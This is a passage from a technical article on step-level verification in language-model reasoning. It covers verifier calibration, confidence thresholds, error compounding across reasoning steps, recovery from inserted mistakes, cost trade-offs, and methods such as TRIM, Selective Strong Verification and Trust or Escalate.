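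The judge's input also affects the results. Jev normally receives the screenshot, the task, the previous actions and the proposed action. When the experimenters added the draft model's reasoning, the success rate on the web tasks fell from 66.6% to 62.5%, below the target model's rate on its own. They attribute this to fluent justifications that make wrong actions more convincing, which is worrying for verifiers whose whole task is to read reasoning.

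The main comparison covers short actions with a recorded right answer, and in the three tasks above each step starts from a correct history, so earlier mistakes don't accumulate. Chains of mathematical reasoning differ on both counts. However, in a smaller test on text, Jev scored 66.6 at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, against 63.0 for a reward model trained on mathematics. Because Jev is closed, outsiders can't examine its weights to learn why it does well, and they depend on its vendor to keep the same version available.

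### What a threshold promises

For a calibrated judge, a threshold limits the error rate. Suppose that a fraction r of the drafts with score r are right. A fraction 1 − r of them are then wrong, and the system accepts a draft only if r is at least the threshold τ. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore at most

1 − τ.

If confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, at most one in ten steps accepted at a threshold of 0.9 would be wrong. *Vanguard* derives this bound, which is 1 − τ for a threshold τ, and shows that it becomes 1 − τ + ε if the score never differs by more than ε from the true frequency of correct steps.

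Jev's scores satisfy the condition on only some tasks. On the household tasks, 99% of the chosen drafts with scores between 0.9 and 0.95 were right. On the web tasks, only 84% of those with scores above 0.9 were right, so a threshold of 0.9 would have led to an error rate of 16% instead of at most 10%. On the phone tasks, nearly 49% of the steps accepted at a threshold of 0.5 were wrong. That is just within the 50% limit, but calibrated scores spread between 0.5 and 1 would have given a lower error rate.

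Picking the best of several candidates makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose half of all steps are easy, with each draft right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each draft right 50% of the time. A judge gives a draft a high score 75% of the time on easy steps and 25% of the time on hard ones. Three quarters of its high scores fall on easy steps, so a draft with a high score is right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%, of the time. A high score of 0.8 is therefore perfectly calibrated for single drafts.

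If the judge scores four drafts of each step and keeps the highest-scoring one, at least one draft gets the high score on 99.6% of easy steps and 68.4% of hard ones. Hard steps then make up about 41% of accepted steps, up from 25%. As a result, 26% of accepted steps are wrong, although the threshold was supposed to limit errors to 20%. Each extra draft gives a hard step another chance to score high by luck, so calibration has to hold for the chosen drafts and not just for drafts in general.

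Extra candidates can still help. On the web tasks, increasing the number of drafts from four to eight raised success by about two points and sent fewer steps to the target model. Jev's threshold also transferred fairly well to new material. At 0.5, it escalated 23% of steps on the development tasks, 26% on new tasks and 23% on websites not in the development data.

### Confident mistakes

Escalating steps by confidence catches a verifier's error only if the verifier has low confidence in that judgment. Mistakes that come from a gap in the model's knowledge are the hardest for any self-assessed signal to catch.

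The faulty division of x² = 5x by x can pass SpecGuard's tests of probability and attention, as noted earlier. If the model never learned that this step can lose a solution, the other signals can miss the error too. Its other samples agree, and its critiques rate the division as correct, so their entropy is close to zero. Its hidden states may look like those of a correct solution, unless the network reading them was trained on labelled examples of this mistake.

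Raising the threshold doesn't help if the faulty step and the sound steps around it all have a confidence of 0.99. Any threshold up to 0.99 leaves the faulty step unescalated, and any higher threshold escalates the sound steps too.

Good calibration doesn't rule out such a gap. Suppose a verifier returns 1,000 verdicts with a confidence of 0.99 and ten are wrong, as calibration requires. All ten could be approvals of the same invalid division, in which case the verifier fails every time that error comes up. On problems where that error is common, the verifier's error rate would be far above 1%.

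Some evidence suggests that a model's gaps in knowledge often show up as measurable uncertainty. Ye and colleagues split the uncertainty in their critiques into hesitation within each critique and disagreement between critiques, which they interpret as a lack of knowledge. Disagreement alone identified wrong verdicts almost as well as total uncertainty did, and they conclude that most of the errors they identified come from the model's lack of knowledge. But this conclusion covers only errors that the uncertainty score could detect. If all ten critiques share the same gap, they don't disagree, and the method records the error as a confident verdict.

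One reason to prefer an external judge to self-assessment is that a judge with different training may not have the same knowledge gap. Without such a judge, finding the weak verifier's confident errors requires sending some of its confident verdicts to the strong verifier, which works only if the strong verifier has the knowledge the weak one lacks.

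## The costs of wrong acceptance, wrong rejection and escalation

A wrong acceptance can make the final answer wrong, while wrong rejections and escalations mainly take extra time and computation. These effects are easiest to compare over a whole solution, where small error rates at each step add up.

### Errors in a long chain

Suppose 5% of drafted steps are bad and the verifier accepts a fifth of those. An undetected error then enters the solution at 1% of its steps. If the errors are independent, a solution of 10 steps has a 90% chance of containing none, but for 100 steps the chance is only

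0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

For 90% of 100-step solutions to be free of error, the rate would have to be about one in a thousand.

This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent, while real errors tend to cluster on hard problems. If half the problems had no undetected errors and the other half had them in 2% of steps, the average would still be 1%, but 57% of the solutions would be error-free.

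Later reasoning may also repair some errors. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance that no error remains after 100 steps is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^100.

When r is four in five, this is 0.998^100, or 82%. The case for tolerating a fallible verifier therefore depends heavily on r.

### How often models repair a wrong step

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) measured this on easy problems in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models the opening of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and had them finish it, then repeated the test with one equation in the opening made false. The table shows percent accuracy over 100 problems.

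| Model | Correct opening | One false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one problem, the altered opening gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 without correcting it and answered 27 instead of 28. Many of the other false equations were much more obvious, such as 40 − 7 = 89. A draft model's own mistakes are usually more plausible, so the test may overstate how well large models would handle them.

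Even a correct step can lower a small model's score. Ministral 3B lost 33 points when an intermediate result appeared in different units, such as seconds instead of minutes. Some of this loss may be unfair, because not every question specified the units of the answer.

Models trained to reason at length recover from wrong steps much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took a model's own correct reasoning, cut it off at one of five points, inserted a wrong step and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. Most models nearly always recovered, and the two strongest kept their accuracy above 99% even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between. But they used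 only problems that every model had already solved, so the results don't show how often a model recovers on problems near the limit of its ability.

Recovery also depends on which model writes the next steps. In another test, von Recum and colleagues edited the reasoning 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. When the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B took over from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1%, about the same as when it continued its own reasoning (65.3%). Liu and He used the same small model as a draft model in ConfSpec. In a step-level system, the draft model usually writes the step after an accepted error, but the target model may still correct the error when it next writes a step.

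Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from errors. After an edit to their reasoning, the models often wrote "Wait" and checked what came before. Rewriting the earlier reasoning in a more assertive style, without changing its content, lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other edits, including those that introduced wrong steps. A draft model that writes confidently might therefore make the target model less likely to correct errors, though the experiment didn't test this directly. Forcing the models to write "Wait" helped little on logic problems, increasing recovery from wrong steps by less than one percentage point.

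Repair takes time too. After an inserted wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more reasoning than in their original solutions. The ninth wrote nearly five times as much, but it did so even when the inserted step was correct. If repairs make a solution 15% longer, a speedup of 1.5 falls to 1.3.

Evidence from harder problems is less encouraging. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Their accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when they solved the problem from scratch. On ten hard problems from AIME 2024, seeing one failed solution reduced gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 88%.

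Recognizing the error didn't always prevent the damage. Accuracy still fell on most benchmarks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model itself had correctly rejected the failed solution, one model family largely recovered, but gpt-oss-20B remained far below its usual accuracy. They also compared the structure of attempts at a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Attempts made after seeing a failed one resembled it more than attempts made from scratch did.

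These results don't directly contradict the high recovery rates, because a whole failed solution gives a model much more to imitate than one wrong step, and Cheng and colleagues chose problems that the models often got wrong. Their findings still suggest that deleting a bad step is safer than leaving it in the text with a warning. Most step-level systems delete it, though STEER usually doesn't.

The next table applies the repair formula to a 100-step solution with a 1% error rate. For the named models, the share repaired is how often the right answer survived the edit, which is only a rough substitute for r.

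| Errors repaired | Solutions with no error left |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 27.5% (Ministral 3B, GSM8K) | 48% |
| 67% (1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) | 72% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 97% (QwQ-32B) | 97% |

It is therefore reasonable to assume that four in five errors are repaired when a strong reasoning model continues the solution and the problem is well within its ability. That rate is too high for a small draft model and may be too high for many models on hard problems.

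### Small losses on easy problems, larger ones on hard problems

In the July 2026 study *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, a relaxed token check called SpecCascade lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.67 on AIME. SpecCascade builds on min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability under the target model is less than a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. It accepts any drafted token that is not discarded, so the draft model determines which of the remaining tokens is used.

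In the earlier example with "So", "Thus" and "Hence", the target model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a fraction of 0.3, the cut-off is 0.15 and all three words pass. SpecCascade therefore writes "Hence" 60% of the time, as the draft model would, while the target model would write it 20% of the time. This is harmless when the words mean the same thing, but the same rule applies to a choice between a plus and a minus sign.

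Earlier comparisons made such methods look almost free of loss because the baseline target model did not use min-p sampling. Min-p sampling can itself improve accuracy, and this improvement offset the damage from the relaxed check. SpecCascade's losses appear when the target model also uses min-p sampling.

The AIME figure calls for some caution because two problems out of 30 would be enough to produce it. On MATH, which lies between the two in difficulty, the average loss was about 0.9 points, and repeated runs often differed by that much. The loss was clearer for a related rule, typical acceptance, in a system that drafts several candidates for each token. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.8% on MATH and from 36.7% to 27.9% on a multilingual test. A better draft model wouldn't fully solve this, because the system takes the first candidate that passes, even if the target model gives another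 a much higher probability.

Some wrong acceptances do more harm than others. Another family of rules blends the two models' distributions. On programming tasks, versions that did not limit the draft model's influence solved between 50% and 66% of the problems, compared with about 76% for exact decoding. Capping the output probability of tokens that the draft model rated as far more likely than the target model did brought the score back to between 75% and 76%. Most of the damage therefore came from cases where the draft model was confident and the target model strongly disagreed.

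### Rejections that bring no improvement

A wrong rejection wastes the draft and any later steps drafted from it, and makes the system wait for the target model to write a replacement. The wasted work and delay are easy to overlook because they seldom show up in accuracy figures.

Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, measured wasted rewrites in reward-guided decoding. They count a rewrite as wasted if the target model's step scores no higher than the draft it replaced. The expected waste per step is the compute used for a rewrite multiplied by the chance that the system rejects the draft and the replacement is no better. When the system sent 70% of steps to the target model, about 40% of all steps were wasted rewrites, so more than half of the rewrites brought no gain.

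Maheswaran and colleagues give two reasons why the target model's rewrite of a rejected draft may be no better than the draft. Sometimes the reward model gives a low score to a draft that is essentially correct, which is an ordinary wrong rejection. On the hardest steps, the draft may be wrong, but the target model makes the same mistake, so the rewrite is useless even though the rejection was correct. Reducing the wrong rejection rate would not prevent this second kind of waste.

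They train a small router to predict whether the target model would write a better step, not only whether the draft is good enough. They report that this cuts running time by up to about half at the same accuracy. But both the training signal and the measure of waste come from a reward model, so a "better" step is one that the reward model scores higher. Some rewrites counted as wasted may have corrected errors that the reward model missed.

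### The break-even condition

Liu and He give a simple formula for the cost of checking. If a weak check costs W, a strong check costs S and the escalation rate is e, the expected cost of judging one step is

J = W + eS.

This is less than the cost of using the strong verifier every time if W is less than (1 − e)S. For example, a weak check that costs a fifth as much as a strong one lowers the total cost as long as the system escalates fewer than 80% of its decisions.

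Cheaper checks don't guarantee a faster system, because the system also has to draft the steps. Let D be the cost of drafting a step, T the cost of having the target model write one, and A the share of drafts that the system accepts. If the target model writes only the rejected steps, the expected cost per step is

D + J + (1 − A)T.

The target model alone would cost T, so the system gains only if

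D + J < AT.

In words, drafting and judging must cost less than the target writing they save. The two cases below set T at 100.

| Cost per step | A case that gains | A case that loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 15 | 25 |
| Weak check | 2 | 2 |
| Escalated checks | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Rewriting rejected steps | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.75 × 100 = 75 |
| Total | 50 | 108 |
| Speedup | 2.0 | 0.93 |

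The losing case has a larger draft model, harder problems and a less confident verifier, but most of the difference comes from the rejected steps. SpecReason was also slower than the target model alone in Liu and He's tests with a passing grade of 9. It ran at 0.82 times the target model's speed on AIME24, which means it took 22% longer, and at 0.76 times on GPQA.

The formula also shows how a verifier's two error rates affect speed. Suppose 80% of drafts are good, and the verifier rejects 15% of the good ones and accepts 10% of the bad ones. It then accepts 68% of all drafts correctly and 2% wrongly, which gives the 70% in the gaining case. Cutting the wrong rejection rate to 5% would raise acceptance to 78% and the speedup from 2.0 to about 2.4.

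Wrong acceptances also raise the speedup, because each one saves the target model a step, so their harm shows only in the answers. If 2% of steps are wrongly accepted, a 100-step solution has a 13% chance of containing no undetected error. If later reasoning repairs four in five of these errors, the chance that none remain is 67%.

Suppose that one in five wrong acceptances leads to a wrong final answer, and that the target model must then solve the whole 100-step problem again, using 10,000 units of compute. A wrong acceptance then adds 2,000 units on average, compared with 100 for a wrong rejection and 10 for an escalated check. These figures are useful for setting the threshold, but they apply only if someone notices the wrong answer. If nobody does, the harm depends on what the answer is used for.

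ConfSpec and Lookahead Reasoning need a different calculation, because there the target model writes its own version of every drafted step, several at a time. With the costs of the gaining case, drafting five steps takes 75, writing the target model's five versions takes about 100, and judging might add 10. A round then takes 185 and has to add at least 1.85 steps to the solution to break even. If each draft has a 70% chance of acceptance and the system reuses the target model's version of the first rejected step, the average is

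(1 − 0.7^5)/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 2.77 steps,

for a speedup of 1.5. With a 40% chance of acceptance, the average is 1.65 steps, and the system is slower than the target model alone.

### Waiting time, computation, money and hardware

A saving in one of these can be a loss in another. The comparison of the two designs below uses the same made-up costs and a 70% acceptance rate.

| | Target writes only rejected steps | Target writes a version of every step |
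|---|---|---|
| Waiting time per step kept (target alone: 100) | 50 | 67 |
| Steps the target writes per step kept (target alone: 1) | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The second design shortens the wait while nearly doubling the amount of text the target model writes.

The small models can also take up more of the waiting time than their size suggests. Zhang and colleagues timed the stages of reward-guided decoding with a draft model of about one billion parameters and reward and target models of about seven billion each. Drafting took 35% to 55% of the time per step, scoring 16% to 22%, and the target model 22% to 48%. The draft model writes every step, and the target model rewrites only those that fail.

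Because the draft model is small, Zhang and colleagues could move it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task. Their system was 1.01 to 1.42 times as fast as one using only graphics processors, and 1.25 to 1.57 times as energy-efficient.

### TRIM: rewriting only the decisive steps

Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, try to save money by using an expensive model only for steps likely to derail the solution. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes each step and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores it. A router then either keeps the step or has Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite it, and the small model writes the next step.

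TRIM-Thr, the simplest of the three main routers tested, rewrites any step whose score falls below a threshold. TRIM-Agg is a small neural network that takes as input the current score, the lowest earlier score, and the step's length and position. Its training rewards a correct final answer and subtracts a penalty for every token Claude writes.

TRIM-POMDP treats the reward model's scores as noisy evidence about the true state of the solution, which may be correct so far, wrong only in its latest step, or already lost because of an earlier error. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information.) A rewrite is most worthwhile when only the latest step is wrong. A simple threshold can't distinguish this case from a solution that is already lost, so it may keep triggering rewrites that can't help.

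This router assumes that later reasoning never repairs an accepted error. Large reasoning models recover from errors far more often than this implies, but the assumption is closer to the truth for a small model that seldom rechecks its work.

The table shows how many tokens Claude had to write, as a percentage of what it would write alone, to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models. The rival routers assign each problem as a whole to one of the two models. For OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, Kapoor and colleagues used routers trained on AIME.

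| Router | MATH-500 | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-problem router | 54 | 81 | 72 | 46 |
| TRIM-Thr | 25 | 43 | 47 | 35 |
| TRIM-Agg | 17 | 38 | 43 | 32 |
| TRIM-POMDP | 18 | 28 | Not reported | Not reported |

On MATH-500, the published scores imply an accuracy of about 65% for the small model and 82% for Claude. On AIME, they imply about 11% and 28%, so matching Claude's accuracy there would still leave most problems unsolved.

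On MATH-500, TRIM-Thr gains about 2.9 times as much accuracy per Claude token as the best earlier method. Kapoor and colleagues overstate this lead by describing TRIM-Thr as five times as cost-efficient. They compare the percentages by which each method's accuracy gain per Claude token exceeds that of always using Claude, which are 475% for TRIM-Thr and 95% for the best earlier method. The gains themselves are 5.75 and 1.95 times that baseline.

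Returning control to the small model after a rewrite greatly reduces the number of tokens Claude writes. Claude needed 25% of its usual tokens on MATH-500 and 43% on AIME with this method, compared with 39% and 68% when it wrote everything after the first rejected step. At one threshold on AIME, about four in five of the problems that rewrites rescued needed at most three rewrites. This supports the idea that a few decisive errors ruin many solutions.

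Finding those errors requires a good judge. Kapoor and colleagues tested the effect of a poor one by feeding the reward model badly formatted input, which made its scores noisy. On OlympiadBench, TRIM-Thr then needed 83% of Claude's tokens instead of 47%, while TRIM-Agg, trained with the noisy scores, needed 45%. A router can therefore learn to allow for an unreliable judge, whereas with a fixed threshold the judge's errors cause unnecessary rewrites.

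The cost figures count only the tokens Claude writes. They leave out the small model, the reward model and the text Claude has to read before it can continue a solution. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that reading a token with a large model costs 10% to 15% as much as writing one, and say that a cautious allowance for reading would raise TRIM's costs by a fifth. This seems too low. If Claude writes 20% of a solution and reads the 80% written by the small model at an eighth of the price, reading adds 50% to the bill. It adds more if the service charges for the whole history at every call.

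Kapoor and colleagues measured how long TRIM-Thr takes on two graphics processors with Qwen2.5 models, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the drafts. On MATH-500, a 32-billion-parameter target model alone took 17.1 seconds per problem, and TRIM-Thr took between 6.2 and 12.1 seconds, depending on the threshold. With a 7-billion-parameter target model, the time fell from 10.3 seconds to between 6.4 and 9.5. At the strictest threshold, TRIM-Thr was 1.41 times as fast as the larger target model alone, but only 1.08 times as fast as the smaller one, which has less writing time to save. Kapoor and colleagues don't report accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear which speedups are possible without losing correct answers.

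## Choosing the thresholds and controlling the error rate

A verifier that can accept, reject or escalate a step needs one threshold above which it accepts and another below which it rejects. If we know how much weight to give each kind of error and each use of the strong check, and the weak verifier's scores are calibrated, simple arithmetic gives the best thresholds. Otherwise, a system can adjust its thresholds as it runs so that its error rates settle near chosen targets.

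### Abstaining and deferring

Chow worked out in 1970 that a classifier should abstain whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is best for someone who has no set penalty for abstaining and wants to answer as many cases as possible within a limit on the error rate.

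Chow's rule needs exact probabilities. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using it with confidence scores estimated from data, and any language model's scores are estimated this way.

In learning to defer, an expert takes over the cases the system declines. The expert may also be wrong, so the decision to defer has to account for both the expert's and the system's chances of being right. Kiyani and colleagues treat their problem as a case of learning to defer, but their strong verifier is right by definition, so escalation has a fixed penalty, like abstaining in Chow's rule.

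### The two-threshold rule

Suppose an escalation costs 1 unit, a wrong acceptance costs a, and a wrong rejection costs b. If the weak verifier gives a step a calibrated probability w of being correct, accepting the step is wrong with probability 1 − w and rejecting it is wrong with probability w. The expected cost is then a(1 − w) for accepting, bw for rejecting, and 1 for escalating.

Escalating costs no more than rejecting if bw is at least 1, and no more than accepting if a(1 − w) is at least 1. The system should therefore escalate when

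1/b ≤ w ≤ 1 − 1/a,

reject when w is lower and accept when it is higher. With a = 10 and b = 2.5, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.9.

| Score w | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of escalating | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.75 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.75 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.375 | 1 | Accept |

The three decisions have a total expected loss of 2.25, compared with 3 for escalating every step. If 1/a + 1/b is greater than 1, no score satisfies both conditions, so the strong check is never worth running. The system should then accept or reject, whichever has the lower expected loss.

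ConfSpec applies its default threshold of 0.9 to both verdicts, which means thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 on the probability of "Yes". With calibrated scores, these thresholds would be best only if a and b were both 10. The made-up values in the previous section (2,000 for a wrong acceptance, 100 for a wrong rejection and 10 for an escalated check) give a = 200 and b = 10. The system should then accept a step without escalation only if the step's score is above 0.995.

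Kiyani and colleagues set penalties on the two error rates rather than on individual errors. They divide the penalty on the wrong acceptance rate by the share of steps that are wrong to get a, and the penalty on the wrong rejection rate by the share that are correct to get b. If 30% of steps are wrong, penalties of 3 and 1.75 give the a and b of the example. If 70% are wrong, the same penalties give thresholds of about 0.17 and 0.77, so the system accepts steps more readily in the batch with more wrong steps. Someone who cares about the number of errors should fix a and b instead.

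### Selective Strong Verification

Selective Strong Verification (SSV), the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose, needs neither prices nor calibrated scores. The user chooses a target α for the wrong acceptance rate and a target β for the wrong rejection rate. The system then handles each step as follows:

1. The weak verifier scores the step.
2. If the score lies between the two thresholds, the system escalates the step and follows the strong verifier's verdict.
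3. If the score is above the accept threshold or below the reject threshold, the system usually accepts or rejects the step at once. With a small probability, such as 10%, it audits the decision by asking the strong verifier, and follows that verdict instead.
4. Whenever the strong verifier has judged a step, the system adjusts its thresholds.

The accept threshold moves only when the strong verifier finds a step wrong. If the wrong step scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by

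η(1 − α)/q,

and otherwise it falls by ηα/q. Here η is the step size, which sets how fast the thresholds move, and q is the probability that the system would consult the strong verifier about a step with that score. It is 1 between the thresholds and equals the audit probability outside them.

With α = 0.15, η = 0.05 and an audit probability q of 0.1, a wrong step that an audit finds above the accept threshold raises that threshold by 0.425, while a wrong step between the two thresholds lowers it by 0.0075. The increase is divided by q so that each audited step counts as ten, because the system audits only a tenth of the steps above the threshold. The increases and decreases balance when 15% of wrong steps score above the accept threshold, which is the target. The system updates the reject threshold the same way in reverse, using only correct steps, and never lets the two thresholds cross.

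These movements can be abrupt. An increase of 0.425 moves an accept threshold from 0.9 to 1.325, above any possible score. The system then accepts no step without a strong check until the threshold falls below 1 again, which takes about 43 more wrong steps on average.

Audits are necessary because the system otherwise learns nothing about the steps it accepts. Suppose the accept threshold is 0.5 and the weak verifier gives every step a score of 0.8. Without audits, the system accepts every step, sends none to the strong verifier and never moves the threshold. Small verifiers can come close to this. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) report in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* that two Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gave incorrect solutions to MATH problems average scores of about 0.83 to 0.84.

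Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied a similar lack of feedback in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. Their classifier receives the true label only when it abstains. They prove that, for any μ between 0 and 1, it can keep its mistakes over T decisions to about T^μ while abstaining about T^(1−μ) more times than the best error-free classifier. They also show that this trade-off can't be improved, so fewer mistakes require more abstentions.

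### The guarantee and its slack

For any number of steps fixed in advance, Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the wrong acceptance rate is at most α + Δ. The slack Δ is

Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where q is now the audit probability and N is the number of wrong steps so far. The wrong rejection rate has the same bound, with β in place of α and N counting correct steps.

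For η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the slack is:

| Wrong steps so far | Slack | Limit on wrong acceptances with a 15% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 18% |

If one step in ten is wrong, it takes a million steps to accumulate 100,000 wrong ones. Raising the audit probability to 0.5 reduces the slack after 1,000 wrong steps to 0.16, but the strong verifier then has to check at least half of all steps.

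The proof assumes nothing about the problems, the model that writes the steps or the weak verifier's quality, so even a verifier whose scores contain no information can meet the targets. One example, which ignores the reject threshold, is a verifier that gives every step a score of 0.8. Once an audit catches a wrong step, the accept threshold jumps well above 0.8, and the system sends about the next 57 wrong steps to the strong verifier while the threshold gradually falls. The system then accepts wrong steps again, nine on average, until an audit catches another. Overall, it accepts fewer than 15% of wrong steps. A good verifier would meet the same target with far fewer strong checks.

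### Results on Sudoku and MATH

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on single steps in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that the digit was right, and a program with access to the solution was the strong verifier.

| Who checks | Accuracy (%) | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier, every move | 44.2 | 5.32 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1 | 2.87 |
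| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1 | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0 | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 20% | 36.2 | 0.76 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6 | 0 |

With targets of 1%, SSV keeps 90% of the improvement from strong checking and uses 46% fewer strong checks. Accuracy stays below 45% even when the strong verifier checks every move, presumably because GPT-4o-mini often fails to propose a correct digit.

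On MATH, GPT-4o-mini writes whole solutions, and the system checks them one at a time until it accepts one or runs out of attempts. On the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when the strong verifier checked every solution. The saving is smaller than on Sudoku because the weak verifier's scores are less decisive on MATH and separate correct from incorrect solutions less reliably. It scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 88% of the time at level 2 but only 74% at level 5.

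The error rates settled much closer to their targets than the guarantee requires. With targets of 5% on MATH, they ended between 4.3% and 5.3%. However, Kiyani and colleagues varied the step sizes and starting thresholds by level and target, and a new user wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

The "weak" verifier in these tests, DeepSeek-Chat, is also better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini, whose work it checks. Hajihashemi and Shen reran SSV with their two small Qwen models checking GPT-4o-mini on alternating blocks of easy and hard problems. With both targets at 20%, the wrong acceptance rate ranged from 26% to 84% across the four datasets. The streams were short, with 200 to 600 problems and five responses to each. On a stream with 400 wrong responses, the settings used above give a slack of 0.60, so the guarantee would only limit the rate to 80%.

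The paper's own algorithm, OMVV, learns which of the two models to consult and keeps separate thresholds for each. It met both targets on every dataset at a lower total cost. It also combines the verifier's score with the share of GPT-4o-mini's other responses that agree with the one under review, so some of the improvement may come from this extra signal.

### Limits of the guarantee

Both error rates are calculated as if the strong verifier's verdicts were always correct. This was reasonable in Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, because the Sudoku program had the solution and GPT-4o, the strong verifier for MATH, had the correct answer to compare with. Without such a reference, strong verifiers also make mistakes, especially on hard problems. If the strong verifier accepts 10% of wrong steps, and SSV's two error rates measured against those verdicts are both 15%, then SSV accepts 15% of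 the wrong steps the strong verifier would catch and 85% of those it would miss. Together, these are 22% of all wrong steps. Audits can't reveal this higher rate, because they rely on the same verdicts.

The error rates are also averages over all steps. Suppose 900 of 1,000 wrong steps occur on easy problems, where the system accepts 10% of them, and the other 100 occur on hard problems, where it accepts 60%. The overall rate is then 15%. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest problem-dependent thresholds as future work.

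Even if a verifier's error rates were the same at every level of difficulty, the solutions it accepted would be less reliable on hard problems. GPT-4o-mini's solutions were correct 92.2% of the time at level 2 of MATH and 47.9% at level 5. If a verifier accepted 15% of the wrong solutions and rejected 15% of the correct ones, about 1.5% of the accepted solutions would be wrong at level 2 and about 16% at level 5.

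When the system checks single steps, the guarantee applies to the error rate per step, not per finished solution. In the previous section's example, where 5% of steps are wrong, keeping 90% of 100-step solutions free of undetected errors would require a target of about 2%. With the settings above, the slack would shrink to 2% only after more than 200,000 wrong steps.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) controls an error rate for whole solutions. It trains a simple classifier for each step on labelled solutions, and each classifier uses the verifier's scores so far to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. The method then uses these estimates to calculate how much more likely those scores are in failed solutions than in successful ones. It flags a solution if this ratio ever passes a limit, which is set so that only a chosen share of successful solutions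 would cross it. The guarantee covers wrong rejections, but the same method can limit missed failures instead. Unlike SSV, E-valuator needs labelled examples that resemble the solutions it will check.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a series of models to judge which of two model responses people would prefer. A small model, Mistral-7B, judges first, and the system passes doubtful cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. The method guarantees a limit on the share of the system's verdicts that disagree with people, whereas SSV limits the share of wrong steps that it accepts.

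To set a judge's confidence threshold, Jung and colleagues typically use 500 cases with human labels. They start with a very high threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with the human labels in cases above it, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold in stages and stop before this limit exceeds the user's target. For example, if the target is 10% and the confidence level is 90%, 12 disagreements in 200 cases give an observed rate of 6% and an upper limit of about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is only 7.5%, but the upper limit is just over 10%, so the threshold is too low.

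This allowance for chance matters. Across 1,000 random splits of data on summaries, the full method met a target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of runs. Choosing the lowest GPT-4 threshold whose observed disagreement was below the limit met it in 47.5%, and trusting GPT-4's confidence and setting the threshold at 0.9 met it in 42%.

The drawback is that many cases get no verdict. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a target of 85% agreement left 37% of cases undecided. People often disagreed on these cases too. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the verdicts, but the saving depends on the baseline. Jung and colleagues prompt each judge five times with examples of different people's preferences and average the answers to measure confidence. They report a saving of about 40% compared with running GPT-4 five times on every case, but the system costs 2.8 times as much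 as running GPT-4 once per case. A version that prompts each judge only once costs 34% less than one GPT-4 call per case and leaves 39% of cases undecided.

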